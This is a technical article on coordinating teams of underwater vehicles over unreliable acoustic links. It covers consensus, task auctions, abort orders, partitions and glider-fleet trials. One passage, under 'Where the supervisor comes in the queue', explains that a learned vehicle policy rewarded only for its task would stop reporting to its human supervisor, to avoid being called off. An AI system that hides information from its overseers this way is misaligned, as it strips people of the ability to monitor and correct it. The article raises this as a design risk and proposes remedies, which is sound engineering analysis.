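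Sometimes a vehicle only needs to change depth to improve its acoustic link. At GLINT10, a vehicle called *Unicorn* measured how the speed of sound varied with depth, used a model to predict how much of the signal would get through at each depth, and moved to the best one. It updated the prediction at least every two minutes and the measurements every half hour. Other software could override the choice, for instance to keep the vehicle clear of the seabed.

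Depth affected reception of the 3,350 messages the vehicle sent to a buoy during the trial. At ranges of 1,600–2,000 m, the share received roughly doubled between depths of 20 m and 50 m. It is less certain that the model picked the right depth. Schneider says that at around 800–1,200 m the vehicle was following fine details in the prediction that may not have existed in the water.

A horizontal detour takes longer. At the La Spezia reception rates, a vehicle 1,030 m from its gateway has a 15% chance of getting a message through on each turn. With a turn every 40 s, each message takes about 267 s on average. Travelling to 265 m and back at 1.5 m/s takes 1,020 s, but each message sent from there takes only about 51 s. The detour therefore saves time if the vehicle has at least five messages to send, ignoring any that get through on the way.

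Relays let the vehicle stay where it is, but they take up other vehicles' time. Three relays would divide roughly the same distance into four hops of 265 m. At a 78% success rate per hop, a message would get through all four 37% of the time. Sending it directly four times would use the same number of transmissions and, if losses were independent, succeed between 31% and 48% of the time, based on the reception rates at 960 m and 1,030 m. Losses probably come in bursts, which favours relays, but the advantage of relaying is smaller than it first appears.

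The gateway can also move instead of the vehicle. At GLINT09, an uncrewed surface craft followed a vehicle using the vehicle's status reports and passed the vehicle's data to the operators by Wi-Fi. The vehicle could also control how deep the craft lowered its modem. In the Tiger12 trial of June 2012, a Wave Glider connected a moored underwater instrument to a ship beyond acoustic range, via satellite and a shore station. The link worked reliably for several days.

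Vehicles can also plan to meet within a few hundred metres of each other and exchange large files over a fast short-range modem. Each has to know where it is, because an hour of uncorrected drift in a current can easily exceed the modem's range. Both also need a rule for how long to wait and what to do if the other doesn't come.

### A shared map of where messages get through

All these plans depend on knowing where reception is good. Operators usually set a cautious maximum range in advance. In the November 2025 study from Virginia Tech and the US Naval Research Laboratory, Gao and colleagues propose that vehicles instead learn where reception is good as they go, and share one or two data points per message.

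Vehicles can collect the data from their normal transmissions. Because each vehicle transmits in a known time slot, a receiver can record a failure when a slot passes without a message. The sender doesn't know which of its messages failed unless the receiver tells it. Each record contains the east and north coordinates of both the sender and the receiver, and whether the message arrived.

A Gaussian process turns these records into a map. It assumes that links between similar pairs of places behave similarly, with the similarity between records x and x′ falling off as

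k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²)

where l sets how quickly experience in one place stops being relevant to another. A further formula converts the result into a probability of success.

To share its experience of an area, a vehicle picks one or two representative points from its own records. It sends each point's coordinates with its estimate there and the uncertainty. The selection rule is to minimise

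tr(K_NN − K_NM K_MM⁻¹ K_MN)

where the K matrices hold the similarities among all N records and the M chosen points. This is the total uncertainty that would remain at the recorded places if the receiver knew the answer exactly at the chosen points. For a single point z, it reduces to the sum of 1 − k(x, z)² over all the records. If three records lie in a row, each a distance l from the next, choosing the middle one leaves 1.26 and choosing an end leaves 1.61, so the vehicle sends the middle one.

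The rule follows from an upper limit on the difference between the summarised map and the full one. The limit is loose because it includes a second term that stays above zero even if the vehicle shares every record, so reducing the limit doesn't guarantee a better map. The choice also depends only on where the records are, not on whether the messages succeeded, so an isolated, surprising failure gets no preference.

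Gao and colleagues tested the rule on 2,716 records from two sets of runs in Massachusetts Bay and one in Claytor Lake, Virginia. The vehicles used 25 kHz modems, and 44% of the messages arrived. For each of 100 random splits, the software chose points from 65% of the records and predicted the rest. The researchers compared the rule with choosing points at random and with choosing the worst points by the rule's own measure. The table shows the share of correct predictions with two points shared. The number in brackets is a penalty for misplaced confidence. Lower is better, and always answering "50%" would score 0.69.

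| Data | Selection rule | Random points | Worst points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Bay, two vehicles | 69.4% (0.58) | 65.0% (0.63) | 56.2% (0.68) |
| Claytor Lake, two vehicles | 74.4% (0.49) | 74.9% (0.53) | 74.4% (0.61) |
| Massachusetts Bay, three vehicles | 72.7% (0.60) | 69.7% (0.63) | 69.8% (0.65) |

The rule improved most on random choice when the two vehicles in the bay shared only one point each, with 68.4% correct against 59.7%. In the lake, random points were marginally more accurate than the rule's, and even the worst points did just as well, perhaps because outcomes there were so one-sided that the choice of point made little difference. The rule still gave better probabilities, which matter when a planner is deciding whether to take a detour.

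The acoustic data are real, but no vehicle shared these points or acted on the map at sea. The random splits also make the test easier, because many of the records to be predicted were presumably made just before or after records the software had used. Predicting the afternoon's reception from the morning's would be harder. The experimenters fixed l in advance using all the data, left out depth and currents, and didn't compare their map with the cautious fixed range it would replace.

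### Learning what is worth saying

Software can learn by practising how much each message is worth, instead of having engineers assign the values. In *Task-Oriented Sensing and Covert Transmissions for Collaborative Multi-AUV Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulate four vehicles chasing a target in a box of water 1 km square and 200 m deep while an eavesdropper listens. Each vehicle can measure only the target's direction. At every step it decides whether to transmit and how loudly. Training rewards it for how much the message helps its teammates and penalizes it for communication and exposure.

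The trained vehicles transmitted more when the target's position was uncertain and less once they had located it. Their score, the capture rate divided by the number of steps taken, was about 20% higher than with IC3Net, an older method that learns when to transmit but not how loudly. They also scored higher than vehicles that transmitted at every step, which caused messages to collide. The simulation includes delays, interference and failed decoding, but Zhang and colleagues report no test in water. The Goby queue, position compression and the New Jersey threshold rule are simpler, and all have run on real vehicles.

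### Where the supervisor comes in the queue

The reward in that simulation has no term for a human supervisor. A report to the supervisor would use airtime and risk exposure without increasing the reward, so a well-trained vehicle should learn not to send it. The formula for V gives the same result if U measures only the team's task. Worse, if a report might lead the supervisor to call off the mission, it has negative value to a team scored on tracking the submarine.

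In GLINT08, a fixed list of priorities, without any learning, was enough to cut the supervisor off when the vehicle had found something and its behaviour mattered most.

One remedy is to give supervisor reports a value of their own, as Goby does with status reports. This adapts well to a changing channel, but the supervisor's share then depends on how the other values compare. An engineer who raises the priority of track reports also makes the supervisor's information older, perhaps without meaning to. The formula also counts time from when the vehicle last sent a report, so if that report is lost, the next one may still go to the back of the queue as if the supervisor had received the lost one. Counting from the last acknowledged report would avoid this, though acknowledgements take airtime too.

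The alternative is to reserve a share of each vehicle's turns for reports to the supervisor. If a vehicle has a turn every 40 s and reserves one in five, it sends a report every 200 s. The supervisor receives one about every seven minutes if half of them arrive, but only one every 22 minutes if 15% do. Reserving turns therefore doesn't guarantee that the supervisor has recent information. A stricter rule would limit the age of the last acknowledged report and require the vehicle to surface or move closer to the gateway when that limit is reached. On a covert mission this could reveal the vehicle, so the people who authorise the mission need to decide beforehand whether they would rather risk detection or leave the supervisor with outdated information.

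A team can separate some of its traffic if each vehicle carries more than one modem. Rypkema and colleagues describe a four-vehicle seismic survey team in which each vehicle had two, one at 18–34 kHz for navigation and another at 42–65 kHz for data, monitoring and operator commands. Navigation signals couldn't crowd out reports to the supervisor, but the team's other data, which shared the second modem, still could.

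## Can the team be sure that its members agree?

A vehicle that has chosen the right message and sent it still can't tell whether its teammates will act on it. How much this matters depends on what they have to agree on. If they are averaging their estimates of the current, a small disagreement does little harm. If they are dividing up contacts to investigate, a disagreement can send two vehicles to one contact and none to another, which wastes time. If they have to take an irreversible action together, such as switching on active sonar at the same moment, a disagreement may be worse than not acting at all.

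### Agreeing on a number

The standard way for a team to agree on a number without a leader is average consensus. Each vehicle repeatedly moves its own value towards those of its neighbours:

x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + ε Σ_j (x_j(k) − x_i(k))

where x_i(k) is vehicle i's value after k rounds, the sum covers the neighbours it hears from, and ε is the step size. Suppose three vehicles that all hear each other estimate the current at 0.10, 0.16 and 0.25 m/s. With ε = 0.2, one round changes these to 0.142, 0.166 and 0.202. The average stays at 0.17, and each vehicle's distance from it shrinks by 60% a round. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, show that this always works on a connected two-way network if ε is less than one divided by the largest number of neighbours any vehicle has.

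Delay makes the step size critical. Olfati-Saber and Murray worked out how large a delay the method can tolerate in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004). They treat the updates as continuous:

dx_i/dt = g Σ_j (x_j(t − τ) − x_i(t − τ))

where τ is the delay and the gain g sets how strongly a vehicle reacts to a difference. The vehicles converge on the average if and only if

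τ < π / (2λ_n)

where λ_n is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, a matrix that records which vehicles are connected and with what gain. For three fully connected vehicles, λ_n = 3g. With a delay of 40 s, the gain therefore has to stay below π/(6 × 40), or about 0.013 per second. Above that, the vehicles react so strongly to outdated differences that they overshoot, and the disagreement grows. A gain of 0.003 avoids overshooting, but it takes about four minutes to reduce a disagreement to a hundredth of its original size. Ten fully connected vehicles would need a gain below 0.004 just to converge.

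Acoustic links break most of the model's assumptions:

| Assumption | Underwater |
|---|---|
| Every message takes the same time | Delay varies with distance, time slots and failed attempts |
| Links work equally in both directions | One direction can fail while the other works |
| No message gets lost | Many do |
| Vehicles update continuously | Each vehicle transmits once per turn |
| The network doesn't change | Links come and go as the vehicles move |
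| A vehicle compares a neighbour's old value with its own value from the same moment | Achievable, if vehicles store past values and timestamp their messages |

One-way losses don't usually prevent agreement, but they change what the team agrees on. In the example, suppose the third vehicle misses both messages in the first round while the others receive its message. It stays at 0.25, the average rises to 0.186, and the team agrees on that value even if every later message arrives.

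Olfati-Saber and colleagues also describe a 2003 result by Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse for networks whose links keep changing. The team can still agree without being connected at every moment if, over each period of a fixed length, the links that worked at some point would together connect everyone. That is encouraging for acoustic teams, though the result assumes two-way links. The final value depends on which links worked and when, so all anyone can predict is that it will lie between the lowest and highest starting values. If one vehicle's value never changes, for example because its software has frozen, the others will all converge on that value.

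A small team whose vehicles can all hear each other probably doesn't need repeated averaging. Each vehicle can broadcast its original estimate, labelled with its name, and every receiver can calculate the average itself. This takes one round if no messages are lost, and the labels let a vehicle identify whose estimate is missing. Repeated averaging is more useful in large teams where vehicles hear only their neighbours.

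Neither approach gives exact agreement when messages fail, and repeated averaging never quite gives it even when they all arrive. After eight rounds with no lost messages, the first vehicle in the example would have 0.16995 m/s and the third 0.17005 m/s. That difference is negligible for measuring a current, but yes-or-no decisions need a different method. If the team's rule is to leave the area when the current exceeds 0.17 m/s, the third vehicle would leave and the first would stay.

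### Agreeing on who does what

Many decentralised teams share out tasks by auction, and a standard method is the consensus-based bundle algorithm. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, presented it together with a simpler version for vehicles that take one task each. It has no auctioneer:

1. Each vehicle keeps a bundle, which is the list of tasks it has taken, and a table of the highest bid it knows of for each task and who made it.
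2. For every other task, it works out how much its total score would rise if it added the task at the best point in its route. That increase is its bid.
3. Among the tasks where its bid beats the one in the table, it takes the one with the highest bid. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until its bundle is full or it can't win anything else.
4. It sends its table to its neighbours, with timestamps that show how recent the information is.
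5. When it receives a table, it updates its own. Broadly, the higher bid wins, a fixed rule settles ties, and the timestamps identify outdated entries.
6. If another vehicle has outbid it for a task, it drops that task and everything it added afterwards, because those later bids assumed it would be doing the dropped task.
7. The process repeats until nobody's table changes.

The vehicles don't need identical maps or position estimates, because they compare only the bids. A vehicle with a poor position estimate may make a poor bid, but the team can still agree on who won.

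Choi and colleagues prove that the vehicles reach a conflict-free assignment. The number of rounds is at most the number of tasks times the number of hops between the two most distant vehicles. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) summarises the other guarantee, that the total score is at least half the best possible.

The result can be as low as about half the best possible total. For example, vehicle A scores 100 for contact P and 99 for contact Q, while vehicle B scores 99 for P and nothing for Q. Each vehicle can take only one contact. A has the highest bid, so it takes P, and the total is 100. If A had taken Q and B had taken P, the total would have been 198.

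The guarantees require the vehicles to bid in synchronised rounds over a network that stays the same and delivers every message. They also require that a task never becomes more valuable to a vehicle because it has taken another one. Travel distances can easily violate this second condition. If two contacts are 5 km away and 100 m apart, neither is attractive alone, but a vehicle that has committed to one can reach the other by travelling about 100 m further.

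The limit on rounds also guarantees less when acoustic links make each round slow. With ten contacts, 40 s per round and everyone in range, the auction could take 400 s, and a submarine at 10 knots would travel about 2 km in that time. If messages needed three hops to cross the team, the auction could take 20 minutes, and the submarine would travel about 6 km. Most auctions finish sooner, but a team can't be sure that its own will.

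### One lost message

Suppose contacts P and Q are 1 km apart. Vehicle A is on the line between them, 200 m from P, and B is 400 m from P. Each contact is worth 100 points, minus one point for every 20 m of travel.

| | Bid for P | Bid for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 90 | 60 |
| Vehicle B | 80 | 70 |

Both vehicles start by claiming P. If their messages arrive, B sees that A has bid 90, drops P and takes Q. If A's message is lost, A still receives B's bid of 80 and correctly concludes that it has won, but B receives nothing and also concludes that it has won. Both set off for P, and neither sees a fault in its own table.

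If A repeats its claim 40 s later and the message arrives, B will have gone 60 m the wrong way, which hardly matters. At the 15% reception rate measured at 1,030 m off La Spezia, the average wait for the claim to get through would be 267 s. In that time, B would travel 400 m and arrive at P, where A would already have been for over two minutes. If Q was the submarine, it could have moved 1.4 km by then.

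Resolving the conflict depends on A repeating its bid, but engineers try to cut repetition when bandwidth is scarce. In the single-task auction in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026), vehicles send only the table entries that have changed. A's entry for P doesn't change after its first broadcast, so under such a rule without any repeats, the conflict could last until the vehicles met. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) reports that sending messages only when certain events occur cuts communication by 52% and produces similar assignments, but it leaves the effect of communication problems to later study. That saving is attractive on an acoustic link, but the method would be risky to adopt before someone has tested it with heavy message losses. A safeguard that needs little bandwidth would be for a vehicle to repeat its bid whenever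 it hears a lower claim for a task it holds. In this example, A would have replied to B in its next turn.

### Asynchronous auctions, and tests with underwater vehicles

Vehicles that miss messages can't keep to synchronised rounds. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) builds on a version of the bundle algorithm that works over an asynchronous channel, so a vehicle can bid and update its task table without waiting for the rest of the team. The table stores a winner, a bid and a timestamp for each task. At three bytes per task, a table of ten tasks would just fill one of the Utah fleet's 30-byte packets.

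That is manageable, but larger teams with more tasks would struggle. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) identifies the traffic needed for consensus as a core limitation when bandwidth is scarce, especially if tasks appear or change during the mission. It describes one variant that splits the team into geographical clusters, each of which solves a smaller problem. This suits underwater vehicles because nearby ones usually hear each other better, but a contact near the boundary between two clusters could still cause a conflict.

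Much of the testing with underwater vehicles has been in simulation. In *Distributed Multi-AUV Coordination in Naval Mine Countermeasure Missions*, Sariel, Balch and Stack used auctions to assign tasks on a mine-countermeasures simulator. They expected noisy communication, uncertain positions and vehicle failures to upset the initial assignments, so their system includes precautions and can reassign tasks during the mission.

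*Tunable Spatial Task Allocation with Application to Maritime Swarms* (2026) uses a different method, in which vehicles adjust the strength of their preference for each site as they learn about each other's preferences. Ten simulated vehicles, with an acoustic range of 3.5 km and a top speed of 1 m/s, divided ten sampling sites in a 6 km square, one each. Even with long intervals between broadcasts, the preferences changed faster than the vehicles moved. Low speed is therefore an advantage, because the vehicles don't travel far before the team settles on an allocation. The study presents this as a step towards trials with real vehicles.

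Some work has been done at sea, including the auctions in the 2017 NATO trial. Australia's defence research organisation, DSTO, planned a simpler exercise with Singapore, using one vehicle from each country, *Mullaya* and *Meredith*. They were to survey an area and then go back and find a target that one of them had detected, communicating only by acoustic modem. Handing over a single target is far easier than dividing ten, but in both cases the vehicles must agree on which of them will go to each target.

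### Acting together or not at all

Suppose two vehicles, A and B, have to switch on their sonars together, because one pinging alone would reveal itself without any benefit. A proposes 14:00. A can't act on the proposal until it knows B received it, so B sends an acknowledgement. But B doesn't know whether its acknowledgement arrived. If it didn't, A will stay silent and B will ping alone. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A wouldn't know whether that message arrived.

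Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, after two army divisions that must attack together and can communicate only by messengers who may not get through. Kuhn (2015), in *The Two Generals Problem*, gives the formal version, in which two participants follow fixed rules, share the same timing, and send messages that can get lost. No set of rules can solve it. The usual proof goes as follows:

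1. Suppose some exchange of messages ends with both vehicles acting, and take the shortest one that does.
2. Whoever sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so it acts either way.
3. Since the vehicles never act alone, the other vehicle must also act without that message.
4. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and there is a shorter exchange that works. This contradicts step 1, unless the vehicles act without exchanging any messages.

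Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain the problem in terms of what each side knows. A's message tells B the plan. B's acknowledgement tells A that B knows it, and A's next message tells B that A knows that B knows. Each message adds one level to this series, but to be certain of acting together, the vehicles need common knowledge, which requires infinitely many levels. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* restates their result that if messages can get lost, the arrival of a message can never become common knowledge.

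The team can work around this result in two ways. The vehicles can accept a small risk. If A sends the plan five times and acts regardless, and each message has a 70% chance of arriving, the chance that A pings alone is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. Or the operators can set the time before launch. Halpern and Moses point out that participants can have common knowledge of whatever was built into all of them beforehand. Two vehicles programmed to ping at 14:00 don't need to exchange messages if their clocks agree. But if a supervisor tries to cancel at 13:50 and only A receives the order, B will ping alone.

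Halpern and Moses also study weaker goals, such as acting within a minute of each other instead of at the same instant. These help when messages arrive late, but not when they never arrive.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved a different limit. In their model, computers must all choose the same value, 0 or 1. Every message eventually arrives, but it may take any length of time, and one computer may stop without warning. The computers have no synchronised clocks and cannot tell a stopped computer from a slow one.

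The proof first shows that there must be a situation in which the group could still make either choice. From there, messages can always arrive in an order that postpones the deciding step. The group may therefore never decide, even though every message is delivered and most of the computers keep working.

| | Two generals | Fischer, Lynch and Paterson |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Any of them may get lost | All arrive, after any delay |
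| Clocks | Allowed | None |
| Breakdowns | None | One computer may stop |
| Impossible | Rules that sometimes lead to joint action and never to one side acting alone | Fixed rules that always lead to a decision and never to conflicting ones |
| Still possible | Joint action with a small risk of failure, or on a plan fixed in advance | Decisions that rely on time limits, or that are almost certain to be reached eventually |

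Fischer and colleagues stress that such problems may still be solvable in practice, but their result shows that engineers need more realistic assumptions about timing or less strict requirements. Underwater vehicles have clocks, so a team can declare a member lost after, say, five missed reports and carry on. But the team can't distinguish a vehicle in an acoustic shadow from one that has sunk, and the shadowed vehicle may come back with the old plan. If the time limit is short, the team will often exclude working vehicles, while a long limit will often keep it waiting for vehicles that are gone.

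### Getting an abort order to everyone

An abort order is less demanding than a joint ping, because a vehicle that stops alone usually does no harm. The order only has to reach everyone. Suppose a supervisor sends it to five vehicles, and each vehicle has a probability p of receiving each copy, independently of the others and of earlier copies. The probability that all five have it after n copies is

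(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)⁵

When p = 0.7, the probability that every member has received the message is 0.17 after one copy, 0.87 after three, and 0.99 after five.

Real losses come in bursts, which makes these figures too optimistic. Suppose each vehicle spends 10% of its time in acoustic shadows that last several minutes and block every message. The rest of the time it receives 78% of messages, so the overall rate is still 70%. Suppose also that the supervisor sends all the copies within a minute.

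| Copies sent | All five receive it, independent losses | All five receive it, losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

The probability of reaching all five vehicles can't exceed 0.59, however many copies the supervisor sends in that minute, because that is the chance that no vehicle is in a shadow. If the shadows have a common cause, such as the transmitter's position, the vehicles will tend to miss the order together. The chance of reaching all five is then higher, at about 0.9, but the failures are worse because no vehicle stops. Spreading the copies over a longer time would help. So would changing the transmitter's depth between copies, as the lead vehicle did at La Spezia. Both take time, which may be short if the abort is urgent.

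The supervisor also wants to know that the order arrived. If losses are independent and each vehicle acknowledges every copy it receives, the probability that the supervisor receives an acknowledgement from all five vehicles after sending five copies is only 0.84. So about 15% of the time, all the vehicles have stopped but the supervisor can't be sure of it.

Partial delivery would be a bigger problem for some of the other orders that Durrant and colleagues plan to add for the Utah fleet, such as following waypoints. If only one of two followers receives a new waypoint, the team has two plans, and nothing alerts either vehicle to the mismatch.

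### When the team splits

If a team of five vehicles splits into groups of three and two that cannot reach each other, the members of each group can still exchange messages and make decisions. The only change each group notices is that the other vehicles have gone quiet.

When the groups are averaging a number, each settles on its own average. Suppose the three vehicles agree on 0.12 m/s and the two on 0.22 m/s. When contact returns, the same procedure brings all five to 0.16 m/s, the correct average for the whole team, without any special steps.

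Tasks are more complicated, because each group may give the missing members' work to someone else. The Australian research agency CSIRO dealt with this in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots exploring underground, where contact also fails often. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) describes how its ground and air robots auctioned tasks among whichever of them could communicate. Two robots might do the same task, or one might not know that another had finished or abandoned a task. The engineers concentrated on rules that would return the robots to a common task list whenever they regained contact.

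A few rules cover most cases underwater:

- If both groups have assigned the same contact, the vehicle with the higher bid keeps it.
- If one group has finished a task that the other still lists as open, the task is finished.
- If a vehicle has given up a task, that cancels only its own claim. In the auctions in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, a late release message can't erase a stronger claim by someone else.

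It helps if the rules give the same result whatever order the messages arrive in, and if receiving a message twice changes nothing. Otherwise two vehicles that reconnect at different times could end up with different lists, even though both have received every message.

In mine clearance, the rule for finished tasks can spread a mistake. If one vehicle wrongly marks a contact as harmless, the error reaches the whole team on reconnection and overrides any plan to look again. A team could reduce this risk by requiring a second vehicle to confirm such entries. The rules also can't reconcile conflicting actions that the vehicles have already taken, only their records. If one group cancelled a joint ping and the other went ahead with it, a shared list afterwards would help only in an investigation.

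### What engineers can do about it

Engineers have several ways to limit the damage from disagreement. Suppose a team of five has split as above, and a vehicle in the group of two was on its way to inspect a contact.

| Approach | Group of three | Group of two | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept duplication | May send another vehicle | Carries on | Wasted travel |
| Expiring assignments | Waits for the assignment to expire, then reassigns the contact | The vehicle stops when the assignment expires | Nobody works on the contact for a while |
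| Safe default | Does what the operators set before launch | Does the same | The mission may stop for no reason |
| Quorum | Can change the plan | Can't change the plan | The smaller group may be the one with the important information |

Accepting duplication is the simplest approach and works well for surveys, where a second search of the same ground can find objects the first missed. If each pass finds 80% of the objects and the misses are unrelated, two passes find 96%. Inspecting a contact twice also does little harm, but duplication is riskier when the task is to destroy something or release a payload.

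If assignments expire, the team can reassign the tasks of a vehicle that vanishes. A vehicle might hold a task for ten minutes and have to renew its claim before then. To keep two vehicles from doing the same task, it has to stop when the ten minutes are up on its own clock, unless it has received an acknowledgement of its renewal. Ten minutes contains 15 turns of 40 s. At a reception rate of 15%, there is a 9% chance that none of 15 renewals gets through, even before counting lost acknowledgements. A vehicle at the edge of its range would therefore often lose tasks it was carrying out well. A longer assignment would make this less likely, but if the vehicle had sunk, its contact would wait longer for another vehicle.

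With a safe default, a vehicle can stop without receiving an abort command. The supervisor can renew the team's permission to continue every 40 s, and a vehicle that misses five renewals in a row stops. With independent losses and a reception rate of 70%, each vehicle would stop needlessly nearly four times a day. Raising the limit to ten missed renewals would reduce this to about once in four months, but a vehicle could then travel 600 m after the supervisor stopped renewing permission. If losses came in bursts, there would be more false stops in both cases. The operators also have to find a default that is safe, since surfacing may be right for a science team but wrong in a shipping lane or on a covert mission.

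A quorum is better suited to decisions that nobody can reverse. The team may act only if a majority of its original members agree, such as three out of five. Any two majorities share at least one vehicle, so if each vehicle votes once and remembers its vote, two groups can't approve conflicting plans. Fischer and colleagues give a similar procedure that works even without clocks, provided that a majority of the computers are running at the start and none of those fails during the procedure. Each computer waits for messages from enough others to form a majority, counting itself. The computers then exchange records of which messages they received, identify one core group, and apply an agreed rule to that group's values.

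Voting takes airtime. If one vehicle in a team of five asks the others to vote, it needs two replies in favour for a majority. If each message has a 70% chance of being received and every vehicle agrees with the plan, it gets those replies 67% of the time when it asks once and 94% when it asks twice. If three vehicles have sunk, the remaining two can never form a majority. Vehicles that miss a successful vote also don't learn its result. They won't approve a conflicting plan, but unless their default is to wait, they may still be carrying out the old one.

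## What do civilian glider fleets show about coordination at sea?

A team can avoid conflicting plans by letting one computer plan for everyone. Oceanographers did this with glider fleets in Monterey Bay, California, in 2003 and 2006. The gliders had no link to each other under water, so a computer ashore sent each one new waypoints by satellite when it surfaced, every two or three hours. Leonard, Paley and colleagues (2010), in *Coordinated Control of an Underwater Glider Fleet in an Adaptive Ocean Sampling Field Experiment*, call the 2006 experiment the largest and longest deployment of coordinated underwater vehicles they knew of.

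These fleets were civilian in purpose, since they measured things like temperature, salinity and chlorophyll, but some of their funding was naval. The US Office of Naval Research sponsored the 2003 programme, according to Princeton University, and also supported the 2006 work.

### Three gliders in a triangle, 2003

The Autonomous Ocean Sampling Network experiment of August 2003 used five deep-diving Spray gliders and, depending on the account, up to ten or twelve shallower-diving Slocums. For most of the month they followed fixed lines and loops without coordination, and strong currents pushed them together. Gliders that are close together measure much the same water, so the bunching wasted part of the fleet's effort.

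In two trials, Fiorelli, Leonard and colleagues (2006), in *Multi-AUV Control and Adaptive Sampling in Monterey Bay*, had three Slocum gliders travel as a triangle for about 16 hours. The planning software moved an imaginary leader along the desired route and calculated each glider's path as if springs connected that glider to the leader and to the other gliders, pushing two gliders apart when too close and pulling them together when too far apart.

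| | 6 August | 16 August |
|---|---|---|
| Planned distance between gliders | 3 km | 6 km, then 3 km |
| Average error in that distance | 423 m (14%) | 394 m (7%), then 651 m (22%) |
| Average error in the position of the triangle's centre | 623 m | 732 m |

(The spacing errors for 16 August leave out the periods when the gliders were still moving into formation.)

In both trials, the centre of the gliders' triangle was furthest off course when the current differed most from the one the software had assumed. Each plan had to be ready before its glider surfaced, so the software relied on current measurements from two dives earlier, about four hours out of date. The triangle was still accurate enough on 6 August for the gliders' combined temperature readings to point correctly towards cold water visible in a satellite image.

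### Neither redundant nor too sparse

The 2006 experiment, called Adaptive Sampling and Prediction, had to cover an area of 22 by 40 km, so the gliders needed to spread out. Leonard, Paley and colleagues (2007), in *Collective Motion, Sensor Networks, and Ocean Sampling*, had proposed scoring a fleet by how much uncertainty its measurements leave in a map of the area. For this, the planners needed to know how similar two measurements are likely to be. In 2006 they assumed a correlation of

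C = exp(−d/σ − t/τ)

where d is the distance between the measurements and t is the time between them. From earlier glider data, they set σ to 22 km and τ to 2.2 days. If E is the average uncertainty left across the map, as a share of what it would be with no measurements, the fleet's score is −log E.

By this formula, if a glider takes a perfect measurement 5 km from a point of interest, 37% of the original uncertainty at that point remains. Adding a second glider beside the first leaves it at 37%, but placing the second 5 km from the point on the opposite side reduces it to 22%.

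The score depends only on where and when the gliders take measurements, not on what they find. The planners could therefore compare patterns before any glider had followed them. They chose closed tracks shaped like rounded rectangles, with two Slocums on opposite sides of each track. A glider's place on its track is its curve phase,

ψ = 2πs/L

where s is its distance along the track from a fixed starting point and L is the length of the track. Two gliders on opposite sides differ by π.

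A glider moves through the water at a nearly constant speed, so it can't speed up to close a gap. Instead, it gains ground by taking a shorter path on the inside of a curve and loses ground by taking a longer one on the outside. Each glider's planned path depends on the relative positions and headings of a few others, so the team needs no leader or timetable.

Zhang, Fratantoni and colleagues (2007), in *Control of coordinated patterns for ocean sampling*, prove that a rule of this kind works for idealised vehicles. They define a quantity that grows when vehicles leave their tracks, head the wrong way or bunch up, and choose controls that never let it increase. The vehicles eventually settle into the pattern. But the proof assumes that there are no currents and that vehicles can change speed, so it gives no guarantee for real gliders.

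### The computer ashore

At sea, the spacing rule ran only on a computer at Princeton University. Paley, Zhang and Leonard (2008), in *Cooperative Control for Ocean Sampling*, describe the planning cycle:

1. A glider surfaces, gets a GPS fix and sends its data and an estimate of the current to a server ashore.
2. It collects the latest waypoints already prepared for it and dives. Waiting for newer ones would leave it drifting among boats.
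3. The computer combines recent current estimates from the whole fleet and predicts where and when each glider will surface next.
4. Starting from those predictions, it applies the spacing rule to simulated gliders and turns their paths into new waypoints for everyone.
5. It checks the waypoints. It rejects the whole list if the glider's last known position is too old, for example, or if later waypoints fall outside a permitted area.
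6. Each approved file gets a message number and an expiry date, in case the satellite link delays it.

The rule was decentralised, since each glider's path depended on only a few other gliders, but one computer applied it for all of them. Leonard and colleagues chose this arrangement because software on the gliders would have needed extensive sea trials, and the gliders had few ways to detect each other over such distances. The drawback, they acknowledge, is that every glider has to contact the shore regularly.

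People could inspect the plans on web pages that showed each glider's position, next waypoints and expected surfacing. To change the pattern, they stopped the software, replaced one file and restarted it.

### Two gliders in a tidal bay

Paley and colleagues tested the system in Buzzards Bay, Massachusetts, in March 2006. For three days, two Slocums circled a 2.8 by 5.6 km rectangle, with a planned separation of 2.8 km, or a sixth of the perimeter.

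In moderate currents, the gliders followed the track and kept their spacing well. When the tidal current became faster than the gliders, both left the track and lost their spacing. They recovered the planned spacing by the end of the third day.

The currents were hard to predict because they changed quickly. Paley and colleagues estimate that current measurements stopped being a good guide after about 3 hours or 2.5 km. Better forecasts might have helped, but a glider can't make headway against a current faster than itself, whatever spacing rule it follows.

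### Twenty-four days in August

The 2006 Monterey Bay fleet had ten gliders. Six Slocums surveyed the interior of the area, while four Sprays patrolled its edges. The Slocums surfaced about every three hours, and the software controlled three to six of them at a time for 24 days. They travelled 3,270 km and collected 10,619 profiles, each a set of measurements from one descent or ascent.

Leonard and colleagues measured spacing error as the difference between the actual and planned phase, divided by π. The tracks were 71 km long, so two gliders on the same track should have been 35.5 km apart. An error of 40% means they were 14.2 km closer together than planned, and 100% means they were side by side.

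The results depended heavily on the current. During one two-day period, the same software controlled three pairs of gliders on three tracks. The spacing error was below 10% for the pair in the weakest current and 10–40% for the pair in a moderate current. The pair in the strongest current did worst. One glider hardly moved for more than 12 hours and the other passed it, though their spacing recovered by the end of the period.

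In early August, a strengthening current had almost stopped four of the five gliders then under control. People reversed the direction of travel on every track. One pair then recovered its spacing, but another didn't, so they briefly sent that pair's two gliders in opposite directions around their track to separate them.

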